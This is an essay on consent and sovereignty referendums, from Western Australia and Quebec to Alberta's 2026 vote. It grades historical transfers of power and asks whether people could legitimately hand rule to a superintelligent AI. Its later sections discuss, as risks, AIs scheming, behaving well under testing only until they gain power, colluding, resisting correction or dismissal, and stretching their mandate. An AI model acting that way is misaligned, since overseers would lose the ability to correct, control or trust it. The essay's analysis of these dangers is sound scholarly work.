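Western Australians voted by more than two to one in 1900 to join the new Australian federation, whose constitution described the union as "indissoluble". Many came to resent tariffs that protected factories in the east and raised costs for their own farmers and miners. In April 1933, during the Depression, they voted to leave by 138,653 to 70,706, a majority of 66 percent. On the same day they replaced the state government, which had supported secession, with a Labor government that opposed it.

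The new government nevertheless sent a delegation to London to petition the British Parliament, because the Australian constitution was part of a British act. In 1935, a committee of both houses considered whether Parliament could receive the petition. It concluded that Parliament had the legal power to change the act, but that by convention it should do so only at the request of the Australian government. The Australian government wanted the state to stay, and Parliament took no action.

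London had a respectable reason, since Australia had become self-governing and breaking it up at one state's request would have been a serious interference. Voters had also sent a mixed message. But the rule let the other side ignore a two-thirds majority without even discussing terms. The campaign faded as the economy recovered and the federal government gave more money to poorer states.

### The Canadian ruling of 1998

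Quebec voted in 1995 on whether to become sovereign after offering Canada a new partnership, and No won with 50.6 percent. The federal government then asked Canada's Supreme Court whether a province could leave on its own. The court answered in 1998 that it could not, because leaving would require a constitutional amendment. It added that a clear majority for leaving, on a clear question, would oblige the federal government and the other provinces to negotiate, a protection Western Australia had lacked.

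The duty to negotiate binds both Canada, which may not ignore the vote, and the province, which may not dictate terms. CBA Alberta (2026), the provincial branch of the Canadian Bar Association, explains that federalism, the rule of law and minority rights must guide the talks, which need not end in secession. If both sides negotiate honestly and fail, the ruling does not give the province a right to secede anyway.

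It also left politicians to decide what counts as clear. Under the Clarity Act of 2000, the federal House of Commons decides this after the vote, considering the size of the majority, the turnout and anything else it finds relevant. Quebec's legislature replied with a law declaring that half the votes plus one is enough. There are good reasons to want more than a bare majority before breaking up a country, but a province cannot know in advance how large a majority it needs, and the parliament of the country it wants to leave will judge whether its majority is large enough.

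### What Albertans voted on in 2026

Separatists in Alberta, a Canadian province where resentment of the federal government is long-standing, tried to force a vote on independence by petition. A court found in 2025 that independence would breach treaties between the Crown and First Nations, the indigenous peoples whose lands cross the province's borders. First Nations had made those treaties with Canada and did not have to accept an independent Alberta as a replacement. In 2026 another judge quashed the approval of a second petition, partly because officials had not considered the duty to consult First Nations.

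Premier Danielle Smith, who wanted Alberta to stay in Canada but faced pressure from separatists in her own party, then had her cabinet order a different, non-binding vote for 19 October. Albertans could choose either "Alberta should remain a province of Canada" or a statement that the provincial government should "commence the legal process required under the Canadian Constitution" to hold "a binding provincial ...".

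Neither answer would have taken Alberta out of Canada. *To Leave or Not to Leave* (Béland and Lecours, 2026) contrasts the wording with that of Scotland's 2014 referendum, which asked simply whether Scotland should be an independent country. If the second option had won, Alberta would still have had to consult First Nations, satisfy the Clarity Act, win another referendum and gain international recognition.

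About three quarters of voters chose to remain. Farrell (2026), in *Final numbers in*, reports a turnout of 70.4 percent, the highest in a provincewide vote since at least 1975. Not all of the other quarter were separatists. CTV News' *'I will honour this mandate'* (2026) quotes a former premier, Jason Kenney, who put committed supporters of independence at 6 to 8 percent of Albertans and thought the rest wanted to send a message. Kenney opposed separation, so his estimate may be too low, but voting for a second vote was a low-risk way to protest.

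Smith promised not to hold another referendum on separation while she was premier, but the promise does not bind her successors. In December 2025 the legislature had already repealed a rule that barred petitions from repeating a question voters had rejected in the previous five years.

The treaty cases raise a difficulty for any exit by majority vote, which may also take out a minority that never asked to leave. Scotland and Northern Ireland both voted in 2016 to stay in the EU, but left with the rest of the UK. Greenland voted against joining the European Community in 1972, but had to join because Denmark as a whole voted in favour. Requiring every minority's consent would give each one a veto, but a people with its own treaty has a strong claim to be asked separately.

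### What made departure possible

Greenland had its own parliament before it left the Community, so it had a body that could call the vote, negotiate and take over the fisheries. Greenlanders had opposed membership by a much larger majority in 1972, but they then had no institution with the power to act on their wishes. Britain kept its parliament, courts and ministries throughout its 47 years of membership. Parliament copied most EU law into British law so that officials and judges would still have rules to apply when EU law lapsed.

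Both also needed people who could do the work. In a February 1982 editorial quoted by Wendel-Hansen, a Greenlandic newspaper asked whether local people could easily replace outside staff if many left. Greenland did not have to find out, because it stayed in the Danish kingdom and could keep employing Danes. Britain had not negotiated its own trade agreements for over forty years, and in 2017 it hired a New Zealander, Crawford Falconer, as its chief trade negotiation adviser. A country can lose skills while keeping the institutions that need them, and one that had left its government to an AI for a generation might find it much harder to hire replacements.

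Western Australia had a working parliament and an experienced civil service, and had governed itself for a decade before it joined the federation, but its larger partner was not willing to let it go. Denmark had promised in 1975 not to oppose Greenland's wishes, and the EU had bound itself in advance, through Article 50, to let members leave. Newfoundland's terms of union with Canada had included no such promise. The remaining members also wanted Greenland's fish and, later, Britain's large market and budget contribution.

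### Whether an easy exit makes a union unstable

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 1991 that constitutions should not include a right to secede. If members can leave whenever they like, a rich region can threaten to go each time it loses a vote, and the others have to make concessions to keep it. Members will be reluctant to share debts, build a common army or make sacrifices for a poorer region if any of them may be gone in five years. Politicians also have more reason to stir up grievances, because they can always offer secession as the remedy.

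Alberta offers some support for this view. In the Government of Alberta's *Premier's address to the province*, Smith told those who had voted for the second option that they had helped change Canada's direction, and listed a pipeline and the end of federal limits on oil and gas among the gains. Other provinces could conclude that threatening to leave works. But a union may also need that pressure, since a member that cannot leave has little protection if the majority treats it badly. The two sides can therefore disagree about whether such concessions are blackmail or overdue fairness.

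The record since 1985 suggests that a right to leave does not by itself pull a union apart. Italy feared that Greenland's departure would set off a wave of separatism, but it did not. No member has followed Britain out of the EU, and nationalist parties in France and Italy have stopped campaigning to leave. The high cost of Brexit probably deterred them, so the pattern may not hold where leaving is quick and inexpensive. Refusing an exit does not remove the demand for one, since Western Australia voted to secede from a federation whose constitution called it "indissoluble".

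The best reply to Sunstein is to make leaving slow but possible. A union can require a notice period, a second vote once people know the terms, and a fair division of debts. These rules discourage bluffing and give the remaining members time to adjust. They protect the right to leave only if people know the rules before they join and someone other than the union decides whether the rules have been met.

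The worry about stability is also stronger for a union of states than for a ruler, because a region that secedes changes borders, armies and debts for everyone else. Voters in democracies dismiss governments every few years without the state collapsing. A people that accepted a new ruler for its existing state would therefore have much less reason to give up the power to change its mind.

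## How often sovereignty votes were free, contested or coerced

Nobody knows what share of sovereignty votes were free. Researchers have counted the votes and recorded most of the results, but there seems to be no dataset with ratings of the pressure on voters in every case. The available figures show how often proposals pass and how often both sides agreed to hold the vote, but neither measures coercion. Many transfers of sovereignty also involved no popular vote.

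### What the 602 referendums include

Earlier lists of sovereignty referendums had about 230 entries at most. Mendez and Germann found 602 between 1776 and 2012, partly because they searched American history, which their predecessors had largely skipped. Their list includes binding and advisory votes, legal and illegal ones, and votes taken at town meetings as well as by ballot. It counts each territory's vote separately, so the 602 entries come from 499 events. The referendum on de Gaulle's 1958 constitution, for example, accounts for 18 entries.

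Almost 90 percent of the votes belong to eight clusters.

| Cluster | Votes | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Formation of the United States | Over 100 | Should a territory become a state? |
| French Revolution | 13 | Should a territory join France? |
| Nation-states in Europe, 1848 to 1870 | 43 | Should the Swiss cantons or Italian states unite? |
| After the First World War | 18 | Which country should a border region join? |
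| Decolonisation | 123 | Should a colony become independent? |
| After communism | 71 | Should a republic leave the Soviet Union or Yugoslavia? |
| Supranational bodies | 49 | Should a country join the EU or NATO, or give the EU more power? |
| Devolution and separatism | 99 | Should a region gain autonomy or independence? |

Many of these votes were about gaining self-government rather than giving it up. More than 220 of those in the decolonisation, post-communist and devolution clusters were about leaving a larger state or gaining autonomy within it. Almost two thirds of the American votes were about admission to the Union, which gave territories supervised from Washington their own state governments. Far fewer than 602 votes could therefore support the first premise of the argument from precedent.

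Most proposals passed, except those to withdraw from a supranational body. Only three such votes had been held by 2012, and only Greenland's ended in withdrawal. Yes votes were highest in the 22 referendums on leaving one state to join another, with a median close to 100 percent. Separatists had organized many of these themselves, as Croatia's Serbs did in 1991.

Mendez and Germann also suggest that results tend to match the organizers' wishes, though they base this on examples and say it still needs systematic testing. One example shows how organizers can get the result they want without fraud, by choosing whom to ask. In March 1991 Mikhail Gorbachev asked the whole Soviet Union whether to preserve it, and won comfortably while six republics boycotted the vote. By the end of the month, Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia, Georgia and western Ukraine had approved independence in votes organized by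 their own authorities.

Mendez and Germann's dataset records each vote's question, type of transfer, turnout and result, but not whether voters were coerced. They warn that sovereignty referendums often take place in conditions far from free and fair, and that quite a few were probably rigged. They do not say how many, so their data cannot be used to calculate an overall rate of coerced consent. A very high Yes share is not a reliable sign of coercion, because boycotts can also produce one. In Northern Ireland in 1973, the vote to stay in the United Kingdom reached almost 99 percent because the Catholic minority stayed at home.

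### Attempts to measure fairness

Newer datasets do not fill the gap. Mendez and Germann offer provisional data up to 2017 on request but have not yet published the update. *REFSTATE DATASET* (Harguindéguy, Sánchez-Sánchez and Sánchez-Sánchez, 2024) lists independence referendums from 1944 to 2021. *Replication Data for* (Rodon, Guinjoan and Ioannidis, 2025), a study of party politics, covers 77 sovereignty referendums and how parties fared before and after them.

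The Referendum Database, which Labud and colleagues use, is far larger, with more than 3,000 national votes on all subjects. Inclusion does not mean that a vote was fair. For example, the entries for 2025 include a consultation in which Viktor Orbán's government asked Hungarians whether Ukraine should join the EU. The government reported 95 percent against, but the consultation had no legal basis and nobody could verify the result independently.

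Kersting and Grömping (2026), in *Direct democracy integrity and the 2017 constitutional referendum in Turkey*, designed a survey to measure the integrity of referendums because they could find no comparative measure. It asks experts 59 questions that together cover every stage of a referendum, from the law to the count. They have tried it on one vote, the 2017 referendum that gave Turkey's president much greater powers. The 45 experts who replied gave that vote an average of 2.5 out of 10, with the lowest scores for campaign finance and media coverage. But nine of them gave it more than seven, and experts on the political right tended to give higher scores. Grading all 602 sovereignty votes this way would be valuable, but people would dispute many of the grades, and no witnesses to the oldest votes are still alive.

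### Approval in democracies and authoritarian states

Referendum proposals are much more likely to pass under authoritarian rule. In *Referendum Policies across Political Systems*, Silagadze and Gherghina compared 620 national referendums held in Europe between 1793 and 2017, on subjects ranging from independence to pensions.

| Type of regime | Referendums | Adopted | Turnout above 70% | Turnout below 50% | Started by citizens |
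|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian | 103 | 94.2% | 67.0% | 2.9% | 0% |
| In transition | 82 | 79.3% | 53.7% | 7.3% | 13.4% |
| Democratic | 435 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 36.3% | 47.4% |

Silagadze and Gherghina attribute the high turnout in authoritarian states to coercion, since people under surveillance may be afraid not to vote. Coercion probably also explains part of the difference in approval, but not all of it. Citizens started almost half of the referendums in democracies, often against the government's wishes, but none in authoritarian states. Turnout rules also defeat some proposals that most voters support. Labud and colleagues report that in June 2025 Italian voters backed five proposals on labour law and citizenship, all of which failed because fewer than half of the electorate took part.

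These figures are also only indirect evidence about sovereignty votes. About six of the 103 authoritarian referendums concerned statehood or foreign affairs, and the study excludes votes in unrecognised or contested territories such as Crimea. Still, a Yes vote under an authoritarian government is weak evidence of what people want, because such governments almost never lose referendums. A Yes vote in a democracy is stronger evidence, because the proposal could easily have failed.

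### Votes that both sides agreed to hold

Researchers can more easily establish whether both sides accepted a vote than whether voters were free. *Pax Populi* (Germann 2022) studies referendums on autonomy or secession and classifies a vote as mutually agreed if key representatives of both the majority and the minority publicly supported holding it on its actual terms. Those representatives must include at least the central government and the leaders of the separatist group. It classifies all other votes as unilateral. Separatists organized about three quarters of these, and central governments the rest.

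Germann's sample covers 290 disputes between states and ethnic groups from 1946 to 2012. It includes 106 referendums, of which 45 (42 percent) were held by agreement and 61 (58 percent) were unilateral. Agreement was rarer for votes on outright secession, at only 11 of 47. Five of those 11 took place in Soviet republics after the failed coup of August 1991, when independence was "there for the taking".

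These shares depend heavily on which votes one counts. Seven of the 45 agreed votes took place in Bolivia on a single day in 2009. Germann also left out 156 other referendums, 101 of them in colonies, because his sources on ethnic conflict did not cover them. *Self-determination vs. state sovereignty* (Sanjaume Calvet, Harguindéguy and Sánchez Sánchez, 2024) included colonies but covered only independence votes in liberal democracies and the territories they ruled. In its count, the central government had agreed to 58 of the 70 votes, or 83 percent.

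Classifying a vote as agreed or unilateral does not establish whether it was free. Lithuania's referendum of February 1991 counts as unilateral because the Soviet authorities declared it illegal, but that is not evidence that anyone forced Lithuanians to vote Yes. Turkmenistan's vote that October counts as agreed because Moscow no longer obstructed it, which does not show how freely Turkmens voted.

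Agreement seems to matter for peace. In an average year, about 3 percent of the peaceful disputes in the sample turned into separatist war. The risk was about 2 percentage points lower than otherwise in the year of an agreed referendum and the year after, and about 11 points higher in the same period for a unilateral one. Wars already under way were also more likely to end around an agreed vote, but only six such votes took place during a war. Germann controlled for the lasting features of each dispute and for changes in wealth, democracy and regional autonomy, but he cautions that the results are still correlations, because governments and separatists who can agree on a referendum are probably less likely to fight anyway.

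A survey experiment gives better evidence of cause and effect, though only about attitudes. In late 2019, before a British general election, Germann asked users of an online voting guide to imagine a second referendum on Scottish independence. He told half of them, chosen at random, that the British government had agreed to it, and the other half that Scotland's government was going ahead alone. People who identified as English rated the agreed vote 5.9 out of 10 for fairness and the unilateral one 3.9. Their willingness to accept a Scottish vote for independence was 8.1 with agreement and 6.3 without. Among Scots, agreement raised both ratings by only a little over one point. The participants were volunteers, and Scotland had already held one agreed referendum in 2014, so the effect might differ elsewhere.

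Before Montenegro's 2006 referendum on leaving its union with Serbia, supporters and opponents of independence agreed, with the EU's help, that it would need 55 percent of the vote. Independence won 55.5 percent, about 2,000 votes more than it needed, and Serbia accepted the result. This fits Locke's account of why majority decisions bind the minority. Opponents of AI rule would likewise have more reason to accept defeat if they had first agreed to the question, the list of voters and the size of the majority required.

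### Why the recorded votes are not a fair sample

Organizers usually choose when to hold a vote and prefer to do so when they expect to win. Sanjaume Calvet and colleagues found that democratic governments tend to agree to independence votes when they are under electoral pressure and expect a favorable result. These governments are also more willing when the territory has few people, little land or few natural resources. Freely agreed votes are therefore more common where the stronger side has little at stake, as New Zealand did in Tokelau. They are poor evidence of what a government would allow when it had much to lose.

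*Plebiscitarianism Revisited* (Sanjaume-Calvet, 2021) examined 93 independence referendums since 1945 and concluded that few were called to settle the question on the ballot. Some were meant to pressure a government, others to impress foreign states or confirm an existing settlement. Every state that has seceded since 1989, except Kosovo, has held a referendum to support its claim, because other countries now expect one. Even a clear result can leave the outcome unsettled. In Bougainville, 97 percent voted in 2019 to leave Papua New Guinea, and leaders were still negotiating years later (Sanjaume-Calvet, *Statehood, referendums, and the plebiscitarian myth*).

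All these datasets omit votes that never took place. The UN promised Western Sahara a referendum on independence in 1991 and has still not held it. Hitler prevented Schuschnigg's plebiscite on Austrian independence. People in power have most reason to block a vote when they fear losing it, so the datasets contain too few votes that went against those in power.

Transfers made without a popular vote are missing too. At least seven of the sixteen cases in the table below fall outside Mendez and Germann's definition, because a parliament or a group of chiefs made the decision, or because voters were approving a ruler. Conquests in which the inhabitants were not consulted also fall outside it. Even a complete and accurate record of coercion at the polls would therefore give only the rate of coercion in sovereignty votes, which is probably lower than the rate for all transfers of sovereignty.

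### Sixteen transfers judged by the nine tests

The sixteen cases in the table were chosen because each is instructive about at least one test, and they include several notorious failures, so their proportions cannot be generalized to history as a whole.

The grades are judgements. "Partly" includes cases that mostly met a test, and "disputed" means historians disagree or the evidence is too thin. A dash means the test does not apply because nobody cast a vote, voters decided directly rather than through representatives, or refusing would have changed nothing, so there was no alternative to assess. Revocability depends on what people could do under the original terms, so Fiji's independence in 1970 does not count.

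| Case | Honest count | Open outcome | Freedom from force | Open choice | Mandate | Shared terms | Tolerable alternative | Effective refusal | Revocability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scotland, 1707 | Met | Met | Disputed | Partly | Failed | Met | Disputed | Disputed | Failed |
| France, 1800 | Failed | Failed | Failed | Partly | – | Met | – | Failed | Failed |
| Waitangi, 1840 | – | Partly | Met | Partly | Partly | Failed | – | Failed | Failed |
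| Southern Italy, 1860 | Partly | Failed | Disputed | Partly | – | Met | – | Failed | Failed |
| France, 1870 | Met | Failed | Partly | Partly | – | Partly | – | Failed | Failed |
| Fiji, 1874 | – | Partly | Partly | Partly | Failed | Partly | Disputed | Partly | Failed |
| Carinthia, 1920 | Met | Met | Partly | Met | – | Failed | Met | Met | Failed |
| Newfoundland, 1933 | Met | Met | Met | Partly | Failed | Partly | Failed | Disputed | Partly |
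| Saar, 1935 | Met | Met | Partly | Partly | – | Met | Met | Partly | Failed |
| Austria, 1938 | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | – | Met | – | Failed | Failed |
| Newfoundland, 1948 | Met | Met | Met | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Met | Failed |
| Southern Cameroons, 1961 | Met | Met | Met | Failed | – | Disputed | – | Failed | Failed |
| West New Guinea, 1969 | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | Met | – | Failed | Failed |
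| East Germany, 1990 | Met | Met | Met | Partly | Met | Partly | Partly | Met | Failed |
| Denmark, 1993 | Met | Met | Met | Met | – | Met | Met | Partly | Partly |
| Crimea, 2014 | Disputed | Failed | Failed | Failed | – | Met | – | Failed | Failed |

Revocability fails most often, in 14 of the 16 cases. The other two, Newfoundland in 1933 and Denmark in 1993, meet it only in part, because neither people had a guaranteed way to take the power back. Effective refusal fails in eight cases, and mandate fails in four of the seven where it applies. The honest-count condition fails outright in only three cases, so observers who watched only the ballot boxes would have missed most of the defects.

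Adding up the grades would be a mistake, because some passes mean very little. Austria, West New Guinea and Crimea all meet the test of shared terms, since everybody there understood what the occupiers wanted. A vote that fails one test also tends to fail others, because once an army has taken a territory, the outcome is no longer open, voting No is dangerous and refusing has no effect.

Denmark is the only case in the table without a failure, and the Danes gave up less than almost anyone else. The Saar, East Germany and Newfoundland in 1948 fail only on revocability, but that failure did much more harm in the Saar. People in all three places were unable to undo the union, but East Germans and Newfoundlanders could still vote against the government they had joined, while Saarlanders could not. A critic could call the test too strict, since nearly every transfer fails it and Sanjaume-Calvet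 notes that very few constitutions let a territory leave, but that objection does not account for the difference in harm.

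## What earlier recipients of power had that a superintelligent ruler would lack

In all sixteen cases, power went to a person or a group of people. The nine tests come from those transfers, so even if a vote passed all of them, the argument from precedent might still fail at its third premise, that a superintelligent ruler could receive power on the same conditions.

### Three views on handing control to AI

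Some people want AIs to make most important decisions eventually. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog, argues that AIs could be more virtuous, more intelligent and much faster than human decision-makers. Adelstein, who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at the research organization Forethought, points out that nearly every past society did terrible things without recognising them as wrong, and doubts that ours is the first exception.

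He would hand over power only after people had strong evidence that the AIs were not scheming against them. The AIs would also need stable preferences, great skill at moral philosophy and a willingness to keep revising their values. They would first have to prove themselves on smaller tasks, such as running a company, and then advise humans on bigger decisions. Today's AIs are not ready by his standards.

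Bentham's Bulldog favours giving political rights to digital minds, among other routes to AI rule, rather than relying on a single referendum. These minds could become so numerous that they made nearly all decisions. He answers the objection that this would disenfranchise humans by saying that excluding the digital minds would disenfranchise far more beings. He also suggests that people could keep control of the solar system while AIs decided how to use the rest of the universe. He finds it plausible that the quality of decisions matters more than who makes them. If that is right, AI rule might not need anyone's consent, and precedents of consent would matter little.

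Others expect superintelligence to end democracy by default, whether or not anyone votes for it. Democracy depends on a balance of power in which no one person can defeat everybody else. Even a perfectly obedient superintelligence could upset that balance. If the head of a government AI programme controlled one and ignored an order from parliament, nobody could enforce the order, because the AI could defeat the army. Democracy might survive if progress were slow and AI spread so widely that no new system could overpower all the copies of the previous one. It might also survive if the superintelligence itself protected democracy and refused orders to violate people's rights. But the AI would have to resist any attempt to change that commitment, so its designers could not correct a mistake.

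The British government takes a third position. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) reports Andy Burnham's call for nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Burnham wants elected governments to shape AI's future and the G20 to agree on safeguards that would let people notice when an AI is going wrong and step in. He was responding to the prospect of AI improving itself without human direction, not to a proposed referendum on AI rule. Taken literally, "always" would stop later generations from authorizing AI rule even if they had excellent evidence that it was safe, so Locke's objection to binding posterity applies here too. The principle is much easier to defend as a policy for 2026, and Bentham's Bulldog disagrees with it mainly about the long run.

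### A share in the new government

People who joined another state usually got some say in governing it, as Scots and Newfoundlanders did when they gained seats in a larger parliament. An AI has no parliament to join. It also has no territory, so a vote for its rule would not count as a sovereignty referendum under Mendez and Germann's definition. An AI that belonged to a foreign government might be an exception, since accepting its rule would look more like becoming a protectorate.

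Mendez and Germann also exclude Switzerland's 1971 referendum on votes for women, which is the closest precedent for giving digital minds the vote. Swiss men agreed to share power with about as many new voters, so they kept about half the vote. But people can copy software, so digital voters might outnumber humans by 99 to 1. Humans would then have 1 percent of the vote, a smaller share than the 8 percent of House of Commons seats that the Scots had in 1707.

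Readers raised related objections in comments on the Forethought newsletter. One doubted that people would notice any difference between a single AI despot and a republic whose electorate was 99 percent digital. Another predicted that companies and governments would mass-produce digital minds to vote in their interests. Bentham's Bulldog replied that AIs under such control would presumably not be the virtuous ones he has in mind. That is true, but it does not explain how an electoral office could distinguish the two kinds.

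A defender of AI rule can also point out that a superintelligence could listen to every citizen at length, which no member of parliament has time to do, and so might make better-informed decisions than any legislature. But being heard would not enable citizens to outvote or dismiss the ruler, and Greenlanders resented Danish decisions partly because they had not made those decisions themselves.

### Outside powers that could enforce the bargain

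Weak parties to a transfer sometimes had outside help. The Saar had League troops, the Baltic states had Western governments that refused to recognise their annexation, and the Tswana chiefs had support from the British public. Such help was unreliable, as the Papuans discovered when the UN merely took note of the Act of Free Choice. Still, a ruler who broke a promise had to consider how other governments might respond.

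Human rulers also depended on the people they ruled. The first chieftains, in Hume's account, needed consent, and later dictators needed soldiers and clerks who might refuse to obey. An AI that operated the weapons, the police and the tax system on its own would not need that cooperation. If it had copies running in many countries, an enemy also could not capture it as the Prussians captured Napoleon III.

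Other AIs might take over the role of outside powers. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that governments could require leading models from rival companies to agree before acting on a plan, while human and AI investigators watched for collusion. This somewhat resembles the Allied commissions after the First World War. The commissioners checked each other because their governments wanted different things, but in Upper Silesia this led to deadlock. If the AIs often disagreed, people would have to break the tie. If they always agreed, people might not be able to tell whether the plan was good, the models shared a blind spot, or they were colluding.

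AI guarantors could make a deal at the expense of the people they protect, as Britain did when it let Germany have Bakassi. Britain and Germany checked each other, but neither needed the agreement of the local chiefs.

### Rulers and ruled with comparable minds

Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government assume rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. John Rawls holds that political power needs a justification that citizens can follow and accept. Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree if someone could interfere with them at will, even if that person never does, so they need effective means of challenging those in power. Joseph Raz's account is less demanding, since it treats an authority as legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do, which they can judge from its record without understanding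 its reasoning. All three accounts require people to be able to assess their rulers in some way.

Rost examines what happens without that ability. He imagines a superintelligence that at least tries to do the job people gave it. A constitution limits it to certain tasks, humans have a legal right to override it, and its mandate needs regular renewal. He judges this arrangement on six dimensions, after first applying each one to a human institution.

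| Dimension | Question | Human comparison | Problem with a superintelligence | What a solution would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Does it have a right to govern that people can accept? | Sentencing software in Wisconsin, which may inform judges but not replace them | Citizens cannot follow its reasoning | New political theory |
| Accountability | Can people see what it does, demand reasons and impose penalties? | Central banks | Overseers cannot judge its performance independently | Technical progress |
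| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | It must accept limits that it could overcome | Technical progress |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively challenge its power? | The European Commission | The gap in ability itself gives it uncontrolled power | New political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it decide only what lower levels of government cannot? | National parliaments' right to object to draft EU laws | It does almost everything better, so its remit keeps growing | Better institutions |
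| Resilience | Can government survive its failure? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Too much depends on one system | Better institutions |

Rost concludes that if the AI is far more capable than its overseers, the arrangement fails on legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience, regardless of the AI's design. He also finds that safeguards which normally work separately would fail together. A central bank may explain its decisions badly, but legislators can still question its governor and appoint a different one. People would need to understand a superintelligence's performance to judge its explanations or know when to penalize it, so an inability to understand its performance would undermine several safeguards.

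History supports Rost's claim that rulers and ruled have always been comparable in this sense. Lobengula and Menelik both found out how the other side was interpreting their agreements, and the Tswana chiefs learned enough about British politics to influence it. They lacked information or power, but they could understand the other side once they had the information. People ruled by a superintelligence might never understand it, however much it told them. Comparable minds did not guarantee a good outcome, though, since Lobengula lost his kingdom even though he understood how he had been tricked.

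One objection is that Rost gets his result by definition. He assumes an AI that people cannot understand, then finds that it fails tests that require understanding. Rost replies that his framework gives mixed results for human institutions, so not everything fails it. This only partly answers the objection, because none of those institutions was beyond human understanding. In a better reply, he accepts that the framework rests on democratic commitments, and argues that the AI's failures are informative because they reveal an assumption those commitments had always contained.

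A more serious problem is that people can often check an answer they could never have found. A superintelligence might design a flood barrier by methods nobody could follow, yet give engineers calculations they could verify. Rost allows that better tools might solve the problem if an AI's reasoning is only hidden, but he expects a superintelligence's reasoning to exceed human understanding even when fully visible. He may be too quick to assume that its justifications would also be incomprehensible. But the flood barrier is an easy case, because nobody can verify by calculation that a war is worth fighting or that the old should pay more so the young can pay less.

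In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) proposes a partial substitute for understanding every decision. An AI's operators could publish its governing principles, send people short letters explaining decisions that seriously affect them, and provide impartial review. Abiri argues that performing well does not establish a system's right to govern. Social media companies gave far more people a way to publish, but still faced a public revolt over who had authorized them to set the rules. His proposals would suit many of the AI systems that governments use now. But a reviewer would need to be able to tell whether a superintelligence's decision was wrong, and Rost expects people to lack that ability.

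### A record that voters could inspect

When Saarlanders voted in 1935, they could see how Hitler had governed Germany for almost two years. Newfoundlanders knew what Canada paid its pensioners, and some of the chiefs at Waitangi had watched a British governor at work in Sydney. No superintelligence has ever governed a country, so the first people to vote on one would have no similar record to judge it by.

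Voters might have evidence about an AI that no human candidate could provide. Testers could run the AI through thousands of simulated wars, famines and budget crises, then put an identical copy in office. French voters had no such way to test Louis-Napoleon before they elected him president in 1848, and he served under the constitution for three years before overthrowing it.

But an AI that recognised the tests might behave well only until it had power. Examining its internal workings would help if researchers could reliably read its motives. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, warned in a letter to Burnham that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend (Faisal, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, 2026). The institute also said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s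 Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

Moral judgement is especially hard to test. Bentham's Bulldog suggests surveying professional philosophers on whether AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans. Philosophers could certainly recognise an argument that exposed their own mistakes, but they disagree about many of the hardest moral questions, so they have no agreed answers to check an AI's conclusions against. He discussed the essay on Forethought's podcast, where one topic was whether people could tell that an AI was superhuman at philosophy.

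Even a genuine track record might stop being relevant. In Fiji, one British governor protected Fijian land and a later one reopened sales. Updating an AI could change its behaviour as much as replacing a governor changed policy, so voters would need to know whether their evidence still applied to the new version. Rost warns that a superintelligence in office could also influence the measures by which people judged its success. It might be the only one able to tell whether those measures still reflected what people cared about.

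### Human institutions that could take over again

Greenland could leave the European Community, and Britain the European Union, because both still had parliaments and officials able to govern. Under AI rule those institutions might decay even if the AI tried to preserve them, since few people would spend years learning a job that an AI did better. Bentham's Bulldog recommends that any early handover include a legal process for taking power back, similar to a constitutional convention. Newfoundland shows that a legal promise may not be enough if people have no legislature through which to claim it.

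Bentham's Bulldog also sees no obvious reason why leaving power with humans, when it might later pass to AIs, is less risky than giving it to AIs, when it might later pass back, and humans have kept some terrible institutions for centuries. But people who hold power can give it to an AI later, whereas people who have given it up can recover it only if the AI cooperates or they can overpower it. Waiting has drawbacks, especially if humans would make disastrous decisions in the meantime, but it usually keeps both options open.

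He also opposes giving humans a permanent veto over AI decisions, comparing it to letting an amateur veto the chess moves of Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion. The comparison works against interfering with individual decisions. It is less convincing against a power to dismiss the AI, because chess players agree on what counts as winning, while citizens may reject a highly capable ruler for pursuing the wrong goal.

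### A limited power for a fixed term

Suppose voters gave an AI the power to set interest rates for five years, and parliament could dismiss it at any time. Voters would still elect a government to decide everything else, so they would hardly lose their share in government. Other countries could study the results of the first term before trying the same thing. The central bank could keep enough trained staff to take over again.

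The gap in ability would matter less too, because people can see whether inflation is near its target. Rost suggests limiting an AI to fields where people can judge it by results. This would exclude some of the jobs where a superintelligence seems most useful. If an AI were responsible for preventing human extinction, for example, people could not easily tell whether a decade without a catastrophe was due to its skill or to luck.

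The difficulty with limiting a ruler's power by law is enforcement. Early Roman dictators had sweeping powers for at most six months. The most famous of them, Cincinnatus, took office in 458 BC, ended a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost attributes the success of the early dictatorships to conditions outside the law: the dictator was only somewhat more powerful than other Romans, belonged to a society that expected him to step down, and would have suffered if he had refused. These conditions later failed, and in 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life. A superintelligence given authority only over interest rates would keep all its other capabilities. If it could use them to resist dismissal, a fixed term would not protect anyone.

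An AI ruler's powers might also grow with everyone's approval. French voters approved every step from a ten-year consulate to a hereditary empire in under five years. Rost describes how legislatures could hand over one field after another because the AI had done well in the last, and how people could forgive it for exceeding its mandate in an emergency because the result was good. The boundaries between fields are also vague, so an AI in charge of interest rates could argue that it needed a say over taxes. Rost thinks constitutional limits, emergency rules agreed in advance and an independent body to settle boundary disputes could slow this expansion.

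A limited grant of power avoids most of these differences if people can enforce its limits. But then parliament can dismiss the AI and take back its powers, so the AI does not have the final say. The precedent for this arrangement is ordinary delegation to a central bank or the European Commission, and that precedent gives little support to the claim that people could authorize an AI to rule them.

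## Whether all of humanity could be asked

A single country could give an AI a limited power and later take it back. A superintelligence that ruled the whole world would need authority from everyone, and nobody has ever put a question to all of humanity.

A referendum needs a state or a similar body to organize it, and the world has none. The United Nations comes closest, but its members are governments, many of which never won a free election. None has asked its people for permission to place them under a world ruler. If all 193 members signed a treaty giving an AI final authority, they would lack a mandate, as the Scottish Parliament did when it approved union with England in 1707.

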